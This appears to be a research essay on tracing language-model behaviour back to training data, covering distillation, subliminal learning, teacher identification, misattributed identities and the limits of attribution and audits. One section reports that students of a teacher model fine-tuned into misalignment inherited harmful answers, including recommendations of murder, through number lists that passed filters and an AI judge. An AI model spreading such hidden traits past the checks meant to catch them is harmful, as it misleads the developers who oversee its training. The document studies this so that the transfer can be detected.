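Much of the training data for Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, came from other models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the worked solutions. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to safety prompts, so Olmo 3 Think learned when and how to refuse partly from another company's model. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other developers or their cutoff dates, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Without these filters, Olmo 3 Think could have learned to reproduce both.

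One model's mistakes can also end up in another's training data. Ettinger and colleagues checked some of the code by running it against tests that GPT-4.1 had written, so a faulty test could have let a wrong program through.

Student models copy some patterns that have little to do with subject matter. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students tend to use the same sequences of parts of speech as their teachers, but that shared phrases don't reliably identify the teacher. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that students of o1 do too.

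### Subliminal learning

A student model can even acquire a trait from text unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then prompted it 30,000 times to continue a list of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, without the instruction about owls.

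The model named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. Results were similar for four other animals and five trees. Lists from a teacher with no favorite produced no comparable shift, and lists from teachers that favored other animals didn't make the model choose owls more often. The increase therefore came from something specific to the owl-favoring teacher's numbers.

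The effect also occurred with more serious traits. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly harmful, and had it write number lists. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of harmless teachers. A student trained on the same teacher's solutions to grade-school math problems gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, including some that recommended murder, even though the researchers had removed wrong solutions and anything an AI judge found suspicious.

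The lists probably did not contain hints about owls that people had missed. An AI judge could not reliably find any either, and putting the lists in the model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect. The lists also worked only on students that shared the teacher's starting model. If the lists had referred to owls, other models should have learned from them too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly share the same initial weights.

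Cloud and colleagues also prove that a shared starting point is enough to produce a small version of the effect. A simplified derivation shows why. Let θ₀ stand for the shared weights and *d* for the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table of how the model's outputs on some unrelated input respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one gradient step to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the step size. Comparing this movement with the teacher's gives

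$$
d^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\,d\bigr)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0
$$

A square can't be negative, so for any input the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the two models start from different weights, different tables describe how their outputs respond to weight changes, so the expression is no longer a square and the student may move either way. The proof covers one small step, while the experiments used many. The main experiments also gave the teacher an instruction instead of changing its weights, though Cloud and colleagues got similar results with fine-tuned teachers.

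### When the effect fails and how far it extends

Later studies differ on how robust subliminal learning is. Most use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. A setting called rank determines the add-on's size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass a preference for wolves from a teacher copy of Qwen2.5 7B to a student copy. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers at rank 32 but in only 10.3 percent at rank 512, close to the 8.9 percent before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and largely disappeared when they tested the student without the standard Qwen instructions used in training.

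But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all 160 million weights of a much smaller model. They also tested what the teacher and student have to share, using versions of the open Pythia model that differ in initial weights or training data order.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
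|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but the effect is usually faint without one. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language.

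Larger models show the same gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student model and a Llama student model on the same million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training run.

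A teacher model can pass on a skill as well as a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8 percent accuracy at counting letters in one setup, while a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers stayed at 26.6 percent. A Nemotron student scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control, although training directly on letter counting raised that model to 80.9 percent.

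Two studies that Tang and colleagues cite suggest that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Prose can also convey more meaning, so it is less clear that those studies show the same effect. With numbers, transfer is most likely when a company trains a model on the outputs of a closely related one. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on its earlier models' outputs, but outsiders don't know whether any of those models shares a starting point with it.

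### Why a search by meaning misses the source

Suppose an outsider wants to know why the student likes owls. A search of Dolma 3 would return birdwatching guides and children's stories, which can't explain the new preference. A search of the fine-tuning data for text about owls would find nothing, since the data contains only digits, spaces and punctuation.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether the numbers have a hidden meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because cats are said to have nine lives. If such learned associations carried the trait, adding random noise to the weights of both models should weaken the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights play a large part. Even if a trace correctly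 led to the number lists, a reader would therefore not see how they related to owls.

The lists sometimes contain visible patterns. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and these produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. An auditor could look for unusual frequencies, but would need to compare the lists with ones from the same model without the trait.

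Gradient-based methods don't depend on shared meaning, so they might succeed where a text search fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on Llama, Qwen and Olmo models with up to seven billion weights. They ranked the number lists and the individual tokens in them by estimated influence on naming the target animal, then trained new students on different parts of the ranking.

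An influence-function method worked well for a Qwen student that had learned to prefer dogs, since training on only the highest-ranked tenth of the tokens produced as strong a preference as training on all of them. The method was less successful with elephants, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation. In Olmo 3 7B, rankings of whole lists were no better than chance except for dogs. The two methods that only compare gradients had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

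The strongest method overall compared what teacher models with different favorite animals would write and picked out the tokens where they disagreed. An outsider would rarely have access to those models. The researchers also had the number lists, which a proxy corpus would not contain.

### A model that names the wrong developer

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models said another company made them. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. Some named more than one developer, depending on how the question was worded.

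A model may claim to be ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, a practice called distillation, and some of those answers contained the words "I am ChatGPT". A crawler may also have picked up such answers after people posted them online. Human writing could contribute as well, since ChatGPT is the assistant that people discuss most. When iFlytek's Spark model appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it, the company blamed common public datasets. In some cases, the developer may have started from another company's weights.

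*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves as other models. Their answers were otherwise quite different from those of the models they named, so the paper attributes the mistakes to hallucination rather than copying. The difference is good evidence that the models aren't rebranded copies. It doesn't rule out distillation, though, because a model fine-tuned on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers might still write quite differently from ChatGPT.

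The name a model claims is weak evidence for either explanation, because under both, models would most often name the best-known assistants. The language of the question may help narrow down the source. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, which suggests that it learned the claim from Chinese text, but that text could have been web pages or a collection of Wenxin's answers.

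Comparing training stages is more informative. If the base model already continues a conversation by giving the wrong name, post-training can't be the original source. If the name appears only after post-training, the fine-tuning data is a likelier source, though post-training might also bring out something the model learned from web text. The comparison works best when the base model has had no mid-training on other models' answers. Dates also help, since a crawl that ended before a rival assistant's launch can't contain its name. The firmest test would be to retrain the model with the mistaken statements removed from one source at a time, but only the developer can do this for a closed model.

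A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. Before training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues removed responses in which a model gave an identity other than Olmo. They also included 290 prompts about Olmo's identity among about 2.25 million examples. A company that had trained a model on a rival's outputs could do the same, and the model would still keep most of what it had learned from them.

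### Identifying the teacher

Other habits are harder to remove than a name. Rawat and colleagues try to identify the teacher by comparing a student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the student and the earlier version predict them. The score for teacher *k* is

$$
s_k=\ell_{\text{earlier}}(y_k)-\ell_{\text{student}}(y_k)
$$

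where *y*ₖ stands for the teacher's answers and ℓ for a model's average loss per token. Suppose the student has a loss of 1.0 on one teacher's answers and 0.7 on another's. The second teacher looks like the better match, but it may simply write more predictable text. If the earlier version had losses of 1.6 and 0.8, the first teacher's score is 0.6 and the second's only 0.1, so the first is the likelier source.

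Rawat and colleagues trained 19 student models on answers from known teachers, and their method identified the correct teacher from four candidates every time. Choosing the teacher by the student's loss alone mostly gave the wrong answer. For seven public models that other people had trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the method correctly chose R1 from ten candidates in every case. It failed in all seven when the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation because companies such as OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning.

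These tests assumed that the true teacher was among the candidates. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) similarly selects the candidate with the highest score, so an outsider who leaves out the true teacher will wrongly identify another model as the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues therefore also require the top candidate teacher to lead the second by a minimum margin. A margin chosen on their own students gave the right answer in 85.5 percent of cases involving those students but only 53.6 percent of cases involving public models, hardly better than guessing. Adjusting the margin on other students of R1 raised accuracy on the public models to 92.9 percent. Accuracy on the researchers' own students was 60.5 percent when their teachers had not been used to set the margin. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the method named a wrong one for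 5 of the 19 students.

The meaning of a high score also depends on the choice of earlier version. If the earlier version is the same model before fine-tuning, both were trained on the same crawl, so a high score suggests that the teacher's outputs were in the fine-tuning data. If it is an older model with its own crawl, newer web pages written by the teacher could also raise the score. Rawat and colleagues also don't know which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another rewrote it.

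### Where tracing stops in an open corpus

Olmo 3's training data is public, so the corpus includes the answers from its teacher models. The published dataset sizes show where the demonstrations for the 32-billion-parameter Think model came from.

| Source of the answers | Examples | Share | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.76 million | 78% | Math, code, science, precise instructions |
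| DeepSeek R1 | 271,000 | 12% | Chat, safety, other languages |
| Two existing public datasets | 218,000 | 10% | Code and verified problems |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also generated reasoning for the mid-training stage. People wrote some of the prompts, but models whose training data is undisclosed generated nearly all the answers.

A search of this data for the wording of an Olmo 3 refusal, using a tool like OLMoTrace, could lead to an answer that DeepSeek R1 wrote. Crediting that answer may well be correct, since Olmo 3 trained on it and might refuse differently without it. But the search can't show why R1 refuses in those words. For that, a researcher would need to know how a document in R1's training data affected Olmo 3. To a first approximation, the effect of a document *d* is

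$$
\text{effect of } d \;\approx\; \sum_{y} I(y)\,\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial \varepsilon_d}
$$

where *I*(*y*) is the effect on the student of training on the answer *y*, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the teacher writes it, and ε_d is the weight of *d* in the teacher's training. The open corpus lets researchers estimate *I*(*y*). The other factor depends on data that only the teacher's developer has.

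The teacher model may itself have been trained on another model's outputs. Rawat and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's outputs had become more like R1's since its preview version, and that R1 showed signs of influence from o1 or the QwQ preview. They consider these results preliminary. If the results hold up, a solution in Olmo 3's data could reflect a habit that began in an OpenAI model and passed through R1 and QwQ-32B, but a trace would end at QwQ-32B.

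Documentation can reveal links between models that a text search would miss. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an AI agent to follow references through papers, dataset descriptions and code. For Olmo 3, they verified 90 links to other organizations' models and 13 to the Allen Institute's own, including models used only for evaluation. One of the outside models, Qwen3-32B, judged answers during reinforcement learning, which left no text to search for.

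These counts are a lower limit because the agent could follow only documented links. Some of the links it found were new even to the developers. The main paper on DR Tulu, another of the institute's models, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models. An appendix also mentions data from a research tool, and the tool's code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Tracing DR Tulu's behavior further back would require Anthropic's training data.

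## Tests that separate a true source from the nearest public text

Outsiders can't search a closed developer's training data, but anyone with an open-weight model and a public corpus can run six checks on whether a behavior should be attributed to a public page. Each check can provide evidence against that attribution, but none can prove that the model trained on the page.

| Check | Result that counts against the public text | Absent data it can expose |
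|---|---|---|
| Compare with random documents | Random pages do as well | Format or wording that a generating model added |
| Train on the retrieved text | The behavior doesn't follow | Demonstrations or synthetic text in a form the pages lack |
| Compare base and instruct models | The behavior appears only after post-training | Demonstrations, preferences, rewards, teachers' answers |
| Swap the public corpus | A different kind of page comes first | Data that one public corpus has and another lacks |
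| Compare dates | The behavior is older than the page, or changes when public text doesn't | Private data or rewards that came with a new model |
| Require a minimum score | No page reaches it | Any kind, without identifying which |

### Random pages and retraining

A comparison between retrieved and random documents is fair only if the two groups differ in nothing but the property being tested. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* pairs each influential sentence with a random one of the same length and similar word frequency, so neither property can explain a difference. Vetter and colleagues drew their random pages uniformly from the whole corpus, so they may have differed from the high-ranking pages in more than subject.

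Human writing is a useful baseline for verbatim matches. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave production models 3,696 ordinary writing prompts and checked whether strings of at least 50 characters in the answers also appeared in ten terabytes of web text. They ran the same search on stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted after the models' training ended. The median human text contained no match. Film reviews still averaged over 7 percent matching text because some reviewers had plagiarized, so a few copied texts can distort the baseline.

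Training on the retrieved text is a more direct test. If it fails, the text may still have been a source in pretraining, and the substitutes that Morris and colleagues found show that a success doesn't prove the model trained on that text. Researchers still can't rely on scores alone. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

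### Model versions, corpora and dates

If only the instruct model shows a behavior, pretraining pages can't fully explain how often it occurs. However, a model may fail to show something it has learned. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to output memorized text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They then took the 1,000 longest passages and gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5 percent of them correctly, although it had produced all of them before. A related OpenAI model, closer to a base model, completed 75 percent. Outsiders should try several kinds of prompt before deciding that a version lacks a behavior.

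Some models also output text from their post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting OLMo 2 with the special markers that post-training introduces, then comparing its outputs with the released post-training data. Many outputs were exact or very close copies. Outsiders could collect similar outputs from a model whose post-training data is undisclosed. They couldn't confirm that the outputs were copies, but if a habit appeared throughout them, post-training would be a more likely source of that habit.

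Repeating a search in a different corpus shows how much the result depends on what each corpus includes. When Nasr and colleagues compared four public collections, the one-terabyte RefinedWeb contained the least of ChatGPT's memorized text. Nearly all the memorized text they found in the two-terabyte RedPajama also appeared in other collections. They suspect that ChatGPT's training data resembled the Dolma or Pile collections more than RefinedWeb. A researcher who searched only RefinedWeb would have underestimated how much of the text was public. Agreement between corpora built from the same crawls is weak evidence, because they may all lack the same private archive.

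Researchers can also try a different attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents, but agreement was much lower between methods that used different kinds. If a page ranks highly under only one kind of method, its rank may reflect the method more than the model's training.

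A model can't have learned from a page written after its training ended, so dates can rule out a page as the source. Aerni and colleagues used dates to estimate how much text would match the web even if the models hadn't trained on coverage of the events. They asked models for news articles about real events from before and after the models' cutoff dates. The share of text that matched the web was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so just over half of the matches for those events could be stock phrases or text from older stories.

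A late publication date doesn't rule out every sentence in a document as a source. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) warns that a new book can quote older text that was in the training data. An early date proves even less, because a text can be older than the model without being the source of its behavior, as with the old jokes about gremlins in software.

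### When to answer "no source found"

A minimum score would let a tracing method return nothing instead of the nearest page. This works only if true sources score higher than lookalikes, and with standard methods they often don't. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They also added documents that copied the form of the test questions but described irrelevant functions. In one test, comparing gradients directly recovered 1 percent of the true sources. The scores of true sources and other documents overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them.

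Two changes separated the scores completely in that test. Yu and colleagues scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them, because only a few tokens stated the fact. They also changed the loss from −log *p* to −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The gradients of the two losses are related by

$$
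\nabla_\theta\bigl[-\log p\bigr]=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]
$$

If the model predicts a token with 99 percent probability, the usual loss gives that token one-hundredth of the weight that the new loss does. The usual loss can therefore give little weight to the word that states a fact, because the model has learned to predict it so well.

These changes don't solve the problem of a missing source. Suppose a model learned a fact from a private manual, and a public page states the same fact. The model would predict the answer on the public page with high confidence, so the new loss would probably raise that page's score even if the model had never trained on it.

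Tests of abstention point to the same difficulty. Armstrong, who traced financial text to the models that wrote it, let the classifier return every source it couldn't rule out and counted any result other than a single source as an abstention. After paraphrasing, the classifier returned a single wrong source for only 0.3 percent of passages. After a change of style, it did so for 41 percent of passages overall and 86 percent of those from one model. In a separate test, scores for recognizing text from an unfamiliar model ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

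Close relatives of the true source are especially hard to reject. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier that was generally good at flagging images from generators it had not seen in training. It did worst on fine-tuned versions of familiar generators, confidently assigning their images to a known relative. A threshold for text may fail in the same way. It would easily reject an unrelated page, but a public page would be more likely to pass the closer it was to the missing source.

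To choose a threshold, a researcher needs queries whose true source is missing from the index. The researcher can create these by fine-tuning an open-weight model on invented documents, then searching a public corpus that doesn't contain them. Public pages should rarely reach a suitable threshold in these searches. The threshold might still fail for facts learned in pretraining, as Armstrong's classifier failed after a change in style.

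For copied text, a simpler test is to require a long match. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a production model trained on part of a book only when the model reproduces a long, nearly verbatim block of it. They limit the conclusion to that block, except for a few books that they extracted in full. This rule should produce few false credits, but it can't help trace a style, an opinion or a fact restated in new words.

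### How much a public collection misses

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues checked 494 ChatGPT outputs against their nine terabytes of public text and identified 70 as memorized. When they searched Google for the same outputs by hand, they identified 150. More than half of the memorized outputs they found on the web had been missed by the check against their own collection.

Part of the gap comes from the searches' different matching rules. The automatic search required at least 80 percent of an output's tokens to be in exact 50-token matches, while the manual search accepted passages that were nearly verbatim. The other 344 outputs may have been new text or copies of private documents, and a web search can't show which. The counts therefore measure how much of the web the collection missed, and don't include private data.

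Nasr and colleagues would have found more matches with a larger collection, though perhaps not many more. With only 200 gigabytes of their collection, they would have found slightly under 20 percent of the matches. They estimated that doubling the full collection would increase the number of matches by 20 percent. The estimate assumes that the new text would resemble the old, which wouldn't be true of a publisher's archive or a company's code.

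More recent figures also depend heavily on the matching rule. In the 2026 search for book passages described earlier, ignoring punctuation and capital letters cut the missing share from 61 to 26 percent.

Aerni and colleagues found that 7 to 15 percent of the text in models' answers overlapped with web text, depending on the model. They consider this a lower bound on copying, because their web collection ended in March 2022 and the models had trained on newer and private data. The remaining 85 to 93 percent is not an estimate of missing data, since most of what a model writes is new at the length they searched for. None of these searches measures missing preference data, which may leave no copied text in a model's answers.

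### Invented articles with misleading near-matches

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) test whether a method can find the document that supports an answer when other documents look just as relevant. They had models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about fictional people, places and concepts. For each article, they made paraphrases and new documents containing the same key facts. They also made "anti-documents", which keep the article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for an answer.

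Li and colleagues then continued pretraining nine open-weight models, with one to eight billion weights each, on this collection. They asked the models five questions about each article, first plainly and then in four altered forms. One form replaced many of the words according to a code, and another asked the question indirectly. An attribution method had to rank the documents behind each answer, and it succeeded if the original article or a faithful version of it was among the top ten.

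| Form of the question | Best of 11 existing methods | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Unrelated text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

SteerFuse combines ordinary text search with the model's internal activity. ScoringModel is trained on answers paired with their known sources, with anti-documents as examples to reject. ScoringModel was the best method in most cases, but on indirect questions it still missed the source more than 80% of the time. Outsiders also don't have these pairs for a closed model's original training data.

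No method in the benchmark can abstain. The true source is always among the candidates, so the scores don't show what a method would do without it. Li and colleagues leave to future work calibrated confidence, or scores that reflect how likely a source is to be right. Researchers could use their collection to test abstention by deleting an article and its faithful versions from the candidates, leaving the anti-documents, and checking whether the top score falls. A method that gave an anti-document the same confidence as the real article would be unsafe to use on a proxy corpus.

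The benchmark also measures whether a document supports an answer more than whether it caused the answer. The models appear to have trained on the anti-documents too, so a misleading document could have affected an answer it doesn't support. Li and colleagues warn against treating a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

### What a match in the complete data proves

OLMoTrace avoids the problem of missing sources by searching all of a model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that is 4,575 billion tokens from pretraining, 34 billion from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training. The design of the search matters because checking every possible phrase in an answer against every document would take far too long.

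For each starting point in the answer, the system finds where the rest of the answer would belong in its alphabetical index. The entries just before and after that place share the longest opening with that text, so a single lookup gives the longest match from that point. The system can run all the lookups at once. It then drops matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the least probable of the rest, about 5 for every 100 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens.

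Even with complete data, a match doesn't show that the matching text caused the output. In one example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo solved a competition problem and wrote a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line was in a document in the post-training data. That document may have taught the model the calculation, but the model could also have learned the formula elsewhere and worked out the number. If so, deleting the document would have changed nothing. Finding out would require retraining the model without it.

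When a phrase appears in more than ten places, the system picks ten at random to display, so it may leave out the document that mattered most. It can also fail to find a source if the model learned a fact from it but expressed that fact in different words.

### Hiding one kind of data

In the most useful experiment, researchers would take a model whose training data is fully open, hide one kind of data from the attribution index, and measure which of the remaining texts are credited instead. They would know what a correct trace looks like because the model trained on the hidden data. No one appears to have published such a test for a whole kind of data, such as books, preference records or synthetic text.

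*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* comes closest to such a test. It hid the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern and tested whether the most influential of the rest had helped the model learn it. The study removed 60,000 sentences from the Wikipedia training text for each pattern. This lowered accuracy more than removing matched random sentences did, for all 15 patterns and all five starting models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one pattern barely affected the others, lowering accuracy on them by a median of 0.3 points.

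When the direct evidence was hidden, much of the credit went to sentences that had helped the model learn. This is encouraging for proxy corpora, but every ranked sentence was training data. A real proxy also contains pages the model never saw, and any credit to them is wrong. The hidden sentences also came from the same encyclopedia as the ranked ones, whereas a private archive may have no similar text in the index.

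A fuller version could use Olmo 3. Its academic PDFs could stand in for licensed text, and its code for private code. Its synthetic questions, teachers' answers and preference pairs would need no stand-ins. For each kind of data, researchers would first train a model without it to confirm that some behavior depends on it. They would then search the index with and without that data. For the search without it, they would also re-estimate the Hessian without it, because an outsider's estimate would lack the same data.

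The index should also contain decoys, which are public pages that the model did not train on. In a new training run, researchers could set aside random web pages as decoys. For Olmo 3, they could use pages that its builders filtered out, after removing any near-copies of pages the model saw. If decoys took 10 percent of the top places with the full index and 40 percent with one kind of data hidden, the extra 30 points would certainly be misattribution.

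For pages that were in the training data, the outcome to measure is how much of their credit they deserve. Let *R* be the highest-ranked public documents after hiding, *S* the same number of highest-ranked hidden documents, and *U* a random set of that size. Removing each set and training again gives

$$
E=\frac{f(\theta_{-U})-f(\theta_{-R})}{f(\theta_{-U})-f(\theta_{-S})}
$$

where *f* is how often the model shows the behavior. Suppose it does so in 58 percent of answers after losing random documents, 54 percent after losing the public ones and 30 percent after losing the hidden ones. Then *E* is 4/28, or 14 percent, and the public documents deserve only a small part of the credit. A value near 1 would mean that they mattered as much as the hidden source. The measure makes sense only if removing *S* has a clear effect. Researchers would also have to repeat each run, since two training runs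 can differ by chance.

The same experiment would test whether a method returns no source when the true one is missing. Researchers could use searches of the full index to set a threshold for returning a source, then hide the data and count how often the method still returned one.

Compute limits how much of this is practical. Comparing the two rankings takes no new training, but measuring *E* does. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments on small GPT-2 models would take about 730 GPU-hours, even without repeated runs. For Olmo 3, which is far larger, removing mid-training data would mean repeating about 100 billion tokens of training, but removing web pages would mean restarting pretraining, which covers almost six trillion. Researchers would probably have to measure *E* for web pages on smaller models.

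### Searches by developers and audits by outsiders

Developers of closed models could answer many of these questions without releasing their data. They could run outsiders' queries on a private index with a tool such as OLMoTrace, or they could search by meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an index of a full training corpus, split into about 11 billion chunks, that finds the chunks closest in meaning to each part of an answer. This could find a paraphrase that a verbatim search would miss, but like a verbatim match, a close match in meaning doesn't show that the text caused the answer.

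The developer wouldn't always have to show the documents. For a question about licensed news, it might only need to report how many of the top matches came from publishers' archives and how many from web crawls. For preferences and rewards, outsiders could ask how often the reward favored words such as "delve" or "nuanced". OpenAI reported that figure for creature words without revealing any training examples.

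The other option is supervised access, in which auditors work on the developer's computers and take away only agreed results. They could check which data the index includes, compare preferred and rejected answers, and train small models with one kind of data removed. A developer worried about its weights might not have to share them, because Zhang and colleagues found that even an untrained network can give informative scores.

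Verbatim search is cheap by AI companies' standards. OLMoTrace runs on one cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. Influence functions cost much more because they need gradients for the training documents, and fitting the Hessian usually takes another pass through the data. Audits also require paying for specialists' time and a secure place to work. Retraining even one large model for an audit would be hard to justify, so auditors would mostly have to rely on smaller models.

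The privacy objection is harder to answer for some data than for others. Liu and colleagues warn that tracing can make copyrighted, personal or toxic text easier to find. Reporting only the type of source would reduce this risk, but a person could still submit a sentence from a private document and infer from the score whether the model had trained on it. Limiting the number of queries and the precision of scores would help, but would make research somewhat harder. Auditors might also see users' coding sessions or publishers' archives directly, which the people who supplied them may not have agreed to.

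Outsiders would also have to trust that the developer had searched everything. A publisher could test this by submitting passages from an archive it knows the developer licensed for training, and a programmer could do the same with a session shared for training. A missing passage would be a warning sign, though the developer might have filtered it out before training. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the index would let auditors confirm later that nobody had changed it, but wouldn't prove that it was complete. To check completeness, auditors would need to compare the index with the training logs. The disclosure rules described earlier don't give them that access, so they would need the developer's consent or a court order.
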